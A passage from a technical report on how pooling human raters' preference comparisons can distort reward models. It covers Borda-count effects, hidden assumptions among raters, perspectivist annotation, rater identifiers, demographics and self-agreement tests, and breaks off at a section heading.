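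Ranking responses by raters' pooled choices can give a different order from ranking them by average value. Suppose A is better than B by 2 for 60% of raters and worse by 4 for the other 40%. The first group chooses A with probability σ(2) ≈ 88%, and the second with probability σ(−4) ≈ 2%. A is therefore chosen about 54% of the time overall (0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 2%), but its average value is 0.4 lower than B's (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4).

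Stronger feelings among the minority have little effect because those raters already choose B almost every time. If A were worse for them by 40 instead of 4, B's average value would exceed A's by 14.8, but raters would still choose A in 53% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government grants for low-income students. Pooled training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which spares the majority a small annoyance but may leave poorer students unable to afford college.

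With only two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote. With more, the ranking of two answers can depend on what else was in the comparisons. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of user:

| | Value to type 1 | Value to type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
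| Second answer | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third answer | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second answer has the highest average. If the third makes up 2% of the answers that raters see, pooled training also ranks the second above the first. If the third makes up 4%, the order reverses, even though nobody's values have changed and the data are unlimited. This small change is enough because the first two answers are almost tied in direct comparisons.

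The same paper shows how pooling can favour a compromise. One group strongly wants long summaries, an equal group strongly wants short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have a higher average value than medium ones, but a lower Borda count. Although medium summaries win only 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative, an optimizer that maximizes the score would still choose them.

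Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much pooling raters' choices can reduce average value in the worst case. Their model scores values from 0 to 1, and a rater chooses the better answer with probability σ(β × the difference in value), so a higher β means more reliable choices. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 2/β of the best achievable average, which is about 40% when β is 5. For large β, standard training guarantees at most half of that. Developers also usually limit how far the trained AI may move from the original model, and under this limit the worst-case loss grows at least exponentially with β. These results describe the worst possible population, so they are a poor guide to the loss on an ordinary dataset.

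### When the camps assume different things

In the speech example, pooling the two camps put the formal speech 0.13 ahead. That is wrong in both situations, since the real gap is 2 in one direction or the other. Two speeches of nearly equal quality would also produce a gap of 0.13, so the error is not detectable from the gap alone.

Training for average value instead of wins would not solve the problem. The camps' expected advantages for the formal speech, 1.6 and −1.2, average 0.2. That figure is right if the probability that the event is formal is 0.55, the average of the camps' guesses. But if only one user in five is planning a formal event, the formal speech is worse by 1.2 on average. A representative sample of raters can give an accurate picture of people's tastes, but it could still be wrong about users' events.

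Pooling raters' comparisons can also favor a safe compromise. Suppose the formal speech is worth 1 at a formal event and −1 at an informal one, the teasing speech is worth the reverse, and a third speech, polite with one gentle joke, is worth 0.2 at either. The third speech beats the formal one in 52% of pooled comparisons and the teasing one in 57%, so it gets the highest score. If the AI has no way to learn about the event, the third speech is a sensible choice. But once a user mentions a banquet, the formal speech is better than the third by 0.8, and a reward model trained only on vague prompts has no data from which to learn that.

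The AI could also ask what kind of event it is, but automated evaluation may discourage this. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge score responses to underspecified prompts out of 10. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, and responses that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. In WildBench, a public benchmark scored by an AI judge, they found six divisive, underspecified prompts on which one of the models had asked for clarification, and the clarifying response lost on five of them.

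Siththaranjan and colleagues found a middling result in real preference data. In half the comparisons in the HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on the whole set doesn't receive the criterion as an input. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an AI into giving a harmful answer.

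| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 4% | 50% |
| Both, pooled | 25% | 68% |

The pooled model did worse on each task than the model trained for that task. The missing information here is which question the rater was answering rather than what the rater assumed, but it affects the score in the same way.

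Developers can also lose a valid reading of a question when they keep only the winning answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The answer is 1957 if "Malaysia" means the Federation of Malaya, and 1963 if it means the larger country formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. They recruited 20 Malaysians to judge three AI answers to each of 107 prompts. Three people rated each prompt, marking every answer as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so picking one winner would discard an answer that most of that prompt's raters accepted.

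That percentage is weaker evidence of differing assumptions than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The study does show that raters often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice between two answers would hide. Participants' written reasons are better evidence that some of them read the prompts differently.

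### How reward models and AI judges perform on contested items

With only a few raters per item, it is hard to tell a real split from one odd vote. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They compared the raters' average preference with the scores of six leading reward models. For the best of the six, Tulu-3-8B-RM, the correlation was 0.40 on all pairs and 0.17 on the 65% that divided raters most. For a larger model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.11.

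Part of this fall is unavoidable. When raters split evenly, their average preference is close to zero, so there is less variation for any model to predict, and more of that variation comes from chance differences among the 25 raters. The correlations therefore confirm that scores are a poor guide to contested pairs, but they don't show how much better a reward model could do.

AI judges, language models that compare answers directly, also tend to pick a winner even when raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge given a standard prompt picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that raters disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%. When raters were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

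Jha tested three open-weight AI judges on MultiPref, and all of them agreed with the crowd workers' majority more often than with the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points. Jha suggests that these models may have learned from crowd workers' preferences, but could not check. If they did, using AI judges to add data would give crowd workers' preferences still more weight.

Newer judges sometimes appear to outperform people on contested items. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on software tasks, including rating how well a message explains why a programmer changed some code. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the messages that most divided six human raters, the models' agreement with the median human rating was 0.50 to 0.56,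 while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.40.

This comparison is unfair to the humans, because a median of six ratings is steadier than any single person's rating. When the researchers compared each human with the median of the other five, agreement rose to 0.57, slightly above all three models. Choosing items because people disagree on them also biases the comparison against people. In a check on code summaries, the researchers had one human rater act as the judge on items where the other two disagreed. This human also seemed to outperform the other two, by more than GPT-4-turbo did. Across all items, the three newer models almost always agreed with the median less than a human did.

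Some evidence suggests that AI judges can register a split between raters if the answer format lets them express uncertainty, which a format that requires a winner does not. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave models questions about court opinions with a third option, "Unknown/Hard to Say". The models were less certain on questions where the three human raters agreed less.

### The case for pooling

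Pooling is harmless when the camps rank the answers in the same order. It is also harmless when hidden context shifts every answer's value by independent random amounts from the same, reasonably ordinary distribution, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda ranking then matches the ranking by average value. Random mistakes meet this condition, but a hidden prior usually doesn't, because its shifts aren't independent. An assumption that raises the value of the formal speech also lowers the value of the teasing one.

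The Borda count ignores how strongly people feel, which can be an advantage. If options were ranked by average value, a few people with extreme preferences could decide the result for everyone, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous. The Borda count limits their influence, but it also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

Pooling raters is safer when only totals matter. Jha's experts and crowd workers often disagreed on individual pairs, but their choices ranked the six AI models in MultiPref in exactly the same order. This was partly luck, as Jha estimates that switching between the two groups would have a 28% chance of changing the order for six models, 86% for ten and nearly 100% for twenty. Reward models learn from individual pairs, so even a stable ranking of AI systems is little reassurance that pooling is safe for training them.

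The strongest practical argument for a single reward model is cost. Dividing raters into camps leaves less data for each, and Shirali and colleagues point out that separate reward models are expensive to train and store. Asking many people about the same pair also uses money that could buy more varied prompts. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to spend 50,000 labels when training an AI judge to predict what share of people would prefer each answer. One label on each of 50,000 prompts gave a mean squared error of 0.076, while ten labels on each of 5,000 prompts gave 0.097. A second base model showed a similar difference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the labels were spent, because the two versions also used different training methods. The labels also came from another AI playing randomly chosen personas, not from people.

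Even so, the result suggests that developers can estimate the size of a split without asking many people about every pair. But they can't use the same data to identify the groups of raters on each side, because one anonymous label per prompt doesn't show which raters choose alike.

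## Collecting ratings so that camps stay visible

To find camps, an analyst must know which choices came from the same person. Most public preference datasets lack this information. In perspectivist annotation, by contrast, researchers keep and model each rater's labels instead of settling on one correct label.

### From one correct label to many

The practice grew out of crowdsourcing, where many online workers label the same material. In a 2015 essay, "Truth Is a Lie", Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty questioned whether each item has a single true label. According to *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), they also introduced quality measures based on disagreement between raters for relation extraction, the task of identifying how the things named in a sentence are related. In 2020, Valerio Basile used hate speech data to show that an analyst can group raters by how similarly they label.

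*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) calls the approach "data perspectivism" and extends it to fields usually considered objective. It cites research in which agreement on grading ovarian cancer slides had a kappa of only 0.25, and it distinguishes a weak form of perspectivism from a strong one.

In weak perspectivism, researchers collect several labels per item but still produce one answer. They may take a majority vote, give reliable raters more weight, or have experts discuss the item until they agree on a label. In one strict version, researchers ask at least 12 raters a yes-or-no question and discard the item unless the majority is statistically significant, which with 12 raters means at least ten on one side. If the raters came at random from an equal mix of the two camps in the speech example, researchers using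 this rule would discard the comparison about 96% of the time.

In strong perspectivism, researchers keep every label through training and evaluation. They may train a model to predict the spread of labels on an item, or each rater's label separately, and then test it against those labels instead of a consensus.

*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) recommends the weak form for factual questions, such as whether a bill passed, and the strong form for evaluative ones, such as the tone of a political image. Merging labels on an evaluative question favours whichever group supplies the most raters, while keeping all the labels on a factual question can make noise look like a perspective. Disagreements caused by hidden priors don't fit this division neatly. Whether the farewell is formal is a factual question, but no rater knows the answer, so merging their labels can't recover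 it.

There is some evidence that keeping disagreement improves training. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI answers to prompts about gender. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. But each answer had about three ratings, so part of the gain may come from having more data.

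### What 1,200 labels can reveal

Suppose a developer can afford 1,200 labels on prompts like the farewell speech, each comparing a formal answer with a casual one. Raters choose the formal answer 53% of the time. Either the raters form two equal camps, which choose it 83% and 23% of the time, or every rater chooses it 53% of the time.

| How the developer spends 1,200 labels | What the data look like with two camps | What the data look like with no camps |
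|---|---|---|
| One anonymous label on each of 1,200 prompts | About 638 formal choices | About 638 formal choices |
| Five anonymous labels on each of 240 prompts | 2.7 formal choices per prompt, with a standard deviation of 1.1 | 2.7 formal choices per prompt, with a standard deviation of 1.1 |
| Five labels on each of 240 prompts, from 60 identified raters who judge 20 prompts each | Half the raters make about 17 formal choices out of 20, and half make about 5 | Most raters make about 11 formal choices out of 20 |

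With one anonymous label per prompt, each label has a 53% chance of being "formal", whether raters belong to camps with different preferences or every rater picks "formal" 53% of the time. The two explanations predict exactly the same data, so neither a larger budget nor a better statistical method could tell them apart.

Five anonymous labels per prompt can show that raters disagree about a prompt, but not whether the same raters keep siding together across prompts. Adding rater identifiers to the same 1,200 labels makes this easy to determine.

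### Design choices and their costs

An identifier can be a random code, as long as each person keeps the same code throughout and nobody shares it. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, had to drop some codes from published datasets because the personal details attached to each one conflicted, which suggested that several people had used it. Identifiers are easy to record, and their main drawback is the risk to raters' privacy.

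Having several raters label each prompt means covering fewer prompts on the same budget, and for some purposes more prompts are more useful. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared ways of ranking AI systems on a fixed budget, and found that rating many documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. This supports the usual practice of collecting one label per item, but only for overall rankings.

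Raters also need to judge many of the same items. Every prompt in the table poses the same choice, so counting each rater's formal choices is enough. With real prompts, an analyst often doesn't know in advance which answer goes with which assumption, so they have to look for raters who choose alike. Two raters from the same camp would agree on about 68% of prompts like these, and two from different camps on about 32%. But if the developer assigns the 240 prompts at random, two raters share only 1.4 prompts on average, which is too few to tell these rates apart.

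If all 60 raters judged the same 20 prompts, two raters from the same camp would agree on about 14 of them and two from different camps on about 6. But 20 prompts are far too few to train a reward model. A compromise is to give every rater the same ten prompts, plus ten that nobody else sees. This covers 610 prompts, and each rater's answers to the shared ones indicate which camp probably produced their other ten labels.

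The shared prompts are most useful if they are parallel, meaning that raters' choices on them depend on the same assumption. For example, choices about a farewell speech, an invitation and a card might all depend on how formal the rater assumes the event is. Suppose the analyst knows which choices are typical of each of the two camps and assigns each rater by the majority of their choices. The analyst would put 20% of raters in the wrong camp with one parallel prompt, 11% with three, 6% with five and 2% with nine.

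Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, found modest support for choosing related material. They predicted how Reddit users would judge someone's behaviour from comments those users had written elsewhere. Five comments on similar situations gave 71.4% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for five random ones. About 70% of all verdicts went the same way, so the better result only slightly beat always guessing the more common verdict. With 30 comments, the advantage of similar comments over random ones nearly disappeared.

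Whoever writes parallel prompts has to guess the assumption in advance. Raters may also notice the pattern and answer consistently just to be consistent, so it helps to mix in unrelated prompts. Something else, such as length, may also vary along with the assumption. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied PRISM, a dataset in which people rated AI answers to prompts they had written themselves. Of the 12 features measured, length was the one whose effect on ratings differed most consistently between people. If the formal answer were always longer, a preference for long answers would look like an assumption about the event, so the formal answer should be the shorter one in about half the prompts.

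Free-text reasons take time to write and interpret, but they can contain information that scales miss. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. The relative importance people said they placed on seven general qualities, such as factuality and creativity, did not predict how much weight they gave length. The researchers' automatic rules caught only about a fifth of the requests about length, so a more careful reading might reveal more.

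*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) compared raters' written explanations with the same explanations after shuffling the raters' identities within each item. Differences between raters were small but much more systematic than chance would produce, though some may only reflect writing style.

Developers can also repeat some items later to check whether raters give the same answers. They can record response times or ask raters to rank more than two answers, in case simple choices don't identify the camps.

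### How existing datasets compare

Datasets that keep individual labels differ greatly in how often different raters judge the same answers. PRISM has 1,500 participants and, according to *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), 8,011 conversations with 21 AI models. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that each participant wrote an opening prompt and rated up to four answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The prompts are varied and realistic, but no two people rated the same answer.

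DICES-350, by contrast, contains 350 conversations with an AI, and almost all of its 104 raters judged the safety of almost every conversation. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used it with four other datasets, including POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings of Reddit comments. Maurer and colleagues analysed D3CODE, a set of toxicity ratings from many countries. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) sampled 5,002 raters from a larger toxicity dataset.

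The last column below is calculated from the size of each dataset, as if researchers had assigned items at random.

| Dataset | Raters per item | Items per rater | Items shared by two random raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, opening answers | 1 | 21 | 0 |
| DICES-350 | 103 | 347 | 343 |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 8.7 | 50 | 1.5 |
| D3CODE | 32 | 32 | 0.3 |
| Toxicity sample | 5 | 22 | 0.02 |
| Sirotkina's political images | 65 | 15 | 0.2 |
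| Ali and colleagues' AI answers | 3.1 | 5 | 0.01 |

The number of raters per item is a poor guide to how many items two raters share. In D3CODE, thirty-two people judged a typical comment, but two raters picked at random usually have no comment in common. Researchers often hand out items in batches, which means two raters share either a whole batch or nothing. Publishing each item's batch would help, but Maurer and colleagues found that none of the four datasets they analysed included this information.

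Among the datasets used in preference modelling, MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have at most five raters per pair. *Artificial Hivemind* has 25, enough to measure the size of a split fairly well. An analyst would still need raters who judged many of the same pairs to find the camps behind the split. DICES-350 has by far the most overlap between raters, but it is small and contains safety ratings instead of choices between answers.

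### Are demographics worth recording?

Many datasets record raters' age, gender, education or politics, but these groups may not match the camps. Groups do differ on average. In Ali and colleagues' data, men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. But *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found mostly small associations between demographics and how people labelled social media posts about a US election. It used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The largest value was 0.27, between political ideology and labelling a post as speculation.

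An average difference between groups may be a poor guide to any one member. Assuming otherwise is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose 60% of older raters but only 40% of younger ones belong to camp 1 in the speech example. Older raters would choose the formal speech 59% of the time and younger ones 47%, a gap that a large survey would easily detect. But guessing a rater's camp from their age would be right only 60% of the time, while guessing it from their answers to five parallel prompts would be right about 94% of the time. Real groups are similarly mixed. In Ali and colleagues' study, agreement about toxicity was only 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha among the men, and the same among the women.

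In a 2023 study, Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographics improve predictions of individual ratings. They began with a model that has a separate output layer for each rater, then added layers shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For comparison, they assigned people to these groups at random. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a model finds more of the right cases and raises fewer false alarms. For men, F1 was 0.680 without groups, 0.677 with real groups and 0.676 with random ones; for women, it was 0.622, 0.623 and 0.624. None of the differences was statistically significant.

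Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) used a language model and four attributes at once (age, gender, race and education). Demographics improved predictions for raters whose other labels were in the training data, but a rater's identifier improved them much more. For new raters, demographics added almost nothing. The gains from demographics came mainly from raters whose combination of attributes was unique, so the model had probably learned to recognize individuals.

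Zhang and Çöltekin reached the opposite conclusion in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026). They raised F1 from 0.608 to 0.725 on hate speech and from 0.543 to 0.645 on toxicity by using richer combinations of attributes. They argue that the 2023 study missed this effect because it trained a separate output layer for each rater on only about 20 labels, which is too few.

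That criticism is reasonable, but their own baseline has the same weakness, since it also uses a separate layer for each rater. Nearly all the hate speech raters in the test data were also in the training data, so a detailed profile could again have identified the individual rater. The result shows that profiles help to share sparse data between raters, but not that demographics would predict how a new rater judges.

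The evidence from preference data is less encouraging. Chen and colleagues started with a model that ignored who the rater was and correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs of answers in PRISM. They then tried adding different kinds of information:

| Change to the model | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
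| Add written feedback from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| Use a better model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Maurer and colleagues analysed four datasets of harmful language, allowing for differences between individual raters and items. In two of them, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself, though some mattered in combination with others or with features of the text. When they split the raters in D3CODE into two demographically similar halves, only about half of the effects they found appeared in both. In the fourth dataset, raters' attitudes towards the specific comment were more informative, but one of these was whether they thought the comment should be removed, which is close to the rating itself.

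Demographics are therefore worth recording to check whom a dataset leaves out, and perhaps to describe camps after finding them, but they are a poor way to define camps. Asking raters about the missing fact, such as where their colleagues hold farewells, is more likely to be useful.

### Models of individual raters

Xu and Jurgens sort models of disagreement into three families. The oldest assumes that each item has one hidden true label and estimates how reliably each rater reports it. When raters are divided, such a model can wrongly score a smaller camp as unreliable. The other two families predict each rater's own label. One has a shared part that processes the item and a separate output layer for each rater. The other represents each rater r by a short list of numbers, e_r, and predicts the label from e_r and the item. It needs less data per rater, so it can handle thousands of people.

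Orlikowski and colleagues found in 2025 that adding rater identifiers to a model brought its predicted spread of labels closer to the real one, especially on texts that raters disagreed about.

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, studied which raters these models predict poorly. They ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and gave each rater a disagreement score, the average share of other raters who gave the same text a different rating. They also measured sparsity, the share of texts the rater had not labelled. To compare datasets with different rating scales, they divided squared errors by the square of the scale's range.

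Each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised this error by 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033), or 0.4 squared points on a five-point scale. Sparsity had no significant effect (0.001, interval −0.001 to 0.003). Even models designed to represent a small camp are therefore likely to predict its ratings less accurately, although careless raters also disagree with others and may account for part of the effect.

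Surprisingly, having more labels from a person didn't help, possibly because the algorithms mostly learned what raters have in common. Chen and colleagues' findings in PRISM are compatible with this. People differed consistently in what they rewarded, but estimates from two halves of one person's conversations were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. Their simulations showed that a median of six conversations per person is too few to do much better.

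Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset makers who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. That is good advice if raters misunderstand the task. But if guidelines tell everyone to assume a formal event, the model's accuracy may rise only because the guidelines removed the camps from the data, even though users still hold both kinds of event.

### Cost, privacy and careless work

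Perspectivist annotation costs more. Basile and colleagues list the need for several raters as its first drawback, especially in fields such as medicine, and Maurer and colleagues worry that it could exclude research groups with little money. Tracking individual raters can also show that a study needs more of them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item for one kind of test on DICES rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items.

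Developers can reserve the extra raters for items likely to divide people. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found a moderate correlation between disagreement predicted from an item's text and actual disagreement. But the prediction models often underestimated how strongly people would oppose each other on the most divisive items, so a developer relying on them would miss some of the most important cases. Having all raters judge a small shared set of prompts is a useful safeguard. Researchers can also reanalyse existing datasets before paying for new ones.

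The privacy objection is harder to answer. A unique combination of demographic details can identify someone even without a name, and Basile's work on hate speech suggests that labelling patterns alone can reveal something about raters' backgrounds. Developers can reduce the risk by identifying raters with random codes, storing personal details in a separate file and publishing only broad categories. Lowmanstone and colleagues' result on sparsity suggests that predictions are no worse for people who share less data, but the study compared different people and didn't test what happens when someone withholds data.

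Keeping every label also keeps careless ones, since some raters click through quickly to earn more. Basile and colleagues list separating error from subjectivity as an open problem. But the usual remedy, removing raters who often disagree with the majority, can be worse. Suppose camp 1 outnumbers camp 2 by four to one, so the majority nearly always chooses the formal speech. A conscientious rater from camp 2 would agree with the majority 23% of the time and someone clicking at random would do so 50% of the time, so the developer would remove the conscientious rater first.

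It is safer to check raters on comparisons where the hidden prior is irrelevant, such as two copies of a speech, one with the colleague's name wrong. If careful raters pick the correct copy 95% of the time, about 99% of them will get at least eight out of ten such comparisons right, whichever camp they belong to, compared with about 5% of people clicking at random. This check also requires rater identifiers, since nobody can trace ten anonymous labels to the same person.

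## Testing whether a split is stable

Once each rating is labelled with a rater ID, a developer can check whether the people on each side of a split stay there. The even split over the farewell speeches has several possible explanations. The simplest is random noise, where each rater in effect chooses at random, so one answer doesn't help to predict the next. Some raters may have made a labelling error, such as mixing up the two speeches, that they would correct on review. Others may have no settled view and form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A passing state such as fatigue can also push a rater's choices in one direction for an afternoon. Finally, raters may belong to lasting camps, whose members bring the same assumption or taste to every prompt of this kind.

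| Explanation | Same prompt again | Related prompts | A later session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Raters agree with themselves no more than with each other | Choices are unrelated | Choices are unrelated |
| Labelling error | Raters usually correct the choice, unless they misread the instructions | No pattern, unless they misread the instructions | Same as for the repeated prompt |
| Preference made up on the spot | Choices change with wording, order or neighbouring examples | Choices follow superficial cues | Choices change if the cues do |
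| Passing state | Raters agree with themselves within a session | Choices lean the same way within a session | The lean fades |
| Lasting camp | Raters agree with themselves more than with each other | Choices go together if they depend on the same assumption | The pattern returns |

### Asking twice about the speeches

If a rater chooses the formal speech with probability p, and their two answers are independent, they give the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². If every rater chooses the formal speech 53% of the time, two answers agree 50% of the time, whether they come from the same rater or from different raters.

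With camps at 83% and 23%, raters in camp 1 repeat their choice 72% of the time and those in camp 2 repeat theirs 65% of the time, an average of 68%. Two raters picked at random still agree only 50% of the time. The split on the prompt is the same in both cases, and only the repeated answers distinguish them.

The gap between the two kinds of agreement has a simple meaning. Let m be the average of p over all raters.

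1. Two answers from one rater agree with average probability 1 − 2m + 2E[p²], where E[p²] is the average of p².
2. Answers from two different raters agree with probability 1 − 2m + 2m².
3. The difference is 2(E[p²] − m²), which is twice the variance of p between raters.

In the speech example, each camp lies 0.3 from the average, so the variance is 0.09 and the gap is 18 percentage points. High self-agreement alone isn't enough to show a stable split. If every rater picks the copy with the right name 95% of the time, raters agree with themselves on about 90% of such comparisons, and with each other just as often.

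A gap doesn't prove that there are two camps. Raters spread evenly from "never formal" to "always formal" would also produce a 17-point gap, so finding groups takes further statistical work. Asking each rater once more is still a simple first test. Out of 60 raters, about 41 should repeat their choice if the camps exist, compared with 30, give or take 4, if they don't.

### Why parallel prompts are better than exact repeats

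The calculation assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, but a rater may remember the prompt and copy the earlier choice. If raters with no lasting preference copied their earlier choice 36% of the time, they would agree with themselves 68% of the time, as the camps do.

Parallel prompts, such as a farewell speech followed by an invitation and a card, avoid most of this problem because there is no earlier choice to copy. They also help rule out quirks of a single item. A rater who picks the teasing speech twice may just like one of its jokes, which won't appear in the invitation.

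Agreement on parallel prompts can also fall when the camps are real, if raters' choices on the card depend on something other than formality. It therefore helps to include a few exact repeats. High agreement on repeats but low agreement on parallel prompts would suggest that raters remembered their earlier answers, that they reacted to quirks of the items, or that the prompts aren't truly parallel. For both repeats and parallel prompts, the developer should swap the left and right answers between showings, or a rater who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent.

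In *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, Amidei (2020) proposes a way to check a rater's consistency without repeating questions. A rater who prefers the formal speech to the teasing one, and the teasing one to a poem, should prefer the formal speech to the poem. This avoids some of the biases of asking twice, but a single set of three answers is a weak test. Only two of the eight possible patterns of choices are circular, so someone clicking at random passes 75% of the time. Careful raters in both camps would usually pass, so the check can't detect a split.

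### How often raters agree with themselves

Few researchers in language processing check whether raters give the same answer when asked again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that reported raters' agreement with themselves. More than a quarter of these didn't give enough information to work out how long the researchers had waited before asking again, and most of the rest had asked again in the same session.

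Their own experiment produced the 25% inconsistency rate that Xu and Jurgens cite. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 items from each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. The researchers had chosen items that divided earlier raters, so the workers may have been less consistent than they would be on ordinary material.

| Task | Agreement with self | Agreement with others | Gap, in percentage points |
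|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% | 6.1 |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% | 5.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% | 14.0 |
| Does a phrase refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% | 4.3 |

All four gaps are positive, which suggests lasting differences between raters, although the smaller gaps are uncertain because there were so few raters. If the gap on offensive texts came from two camps of equal size, the camps would differ by about 35 percentage points in how often they called a text offensive. The camps in the speech example differ by 60 points.

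The gap is largest when raters judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task that researchers often consider objective. This may be because some raters accept a small, plausible addition as implied, while stricter ones reject it. Every worker's self-agreement fell between 67.5% and 81.5%, so the inconsistency wasn't confined to a few bad workers.

Abercrombie and colleagues suggest using agreement within and between raters to work out why raters disagree on an item. If raters agree with themselves but not with each other, the item probably divides people with different perspectives. If they agree with neither, it is probably ambiguous, difficult or badly labelled.

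The experiment did not confirm this. Two researchers sorted the items into straightforward, subjective and ambiguous ones, and the categories had no significant relationship with the agreement rates (p = 0.26). This was not a strong test, because the sorting was unreliable, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47. Hidden priors can also cause the scheme to misclassify items. The farewell prompt is ambiguous, but if each rater interprets it the same way every time, the scheme will classify their disagreement as a difference in perspective.

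For AI answers, the closest evidence is the three-day repeat in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which ten raters chose the same side 68% of the time. The figure for the two camps is also 68%, but the repeat isn't evidence of camps, because each rater judged answers to their own queries and so can't be compared with the others. Raters repeated 74% of the 46 choices they had first called "much better" and 59% of the 29 they had called "slightly better", a difference that could easily arise by chance with so few choices. The researchers then kept only the strong preferences for training and testing their model.

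In a larger study of moral choices, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants made 60 comparisons per session, in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize the repeats.

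Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual choice, depending on the comparison. Someone who departs from their usual choice 20% of the time gives the same answer on two occasions 68% of the time. People were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. These 404 people may have been unusually reliable, since most of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks didn't complete three sessions.

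Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. The models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features as the study went on. They may have been tired or worked out what mattered to them, and the choices alone can't show which.

Self-agreement usually falls as the interval between ratings grows. Abercrombie and colleagues describe a study of matching words between translations in which consistency declined steadily from one week to two weeks to a month. If raters have two lasting camps and remember some of their answers, self-agreement on the speeches should start above 68% and level off at 68%. It should keep falling to 50% if there are no camps.

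Judgments can be stable for much longer when raters have clear criteria. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), an instructor scored the same student answers twice, about ten weeks apart, and the two sets of scores agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.82. The undergraduate graders were less consistent, and the least consistent one had a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.68.

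One part of a judgment may also be more stable than another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story. When the expert repeated the task months later, the boundaries were much the same, but the labels differed in every myth. Similarly, a rater might always notice that formality matters in a farewell speech but make different assumptions about the event at different times.

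### Preferences made up on the spot

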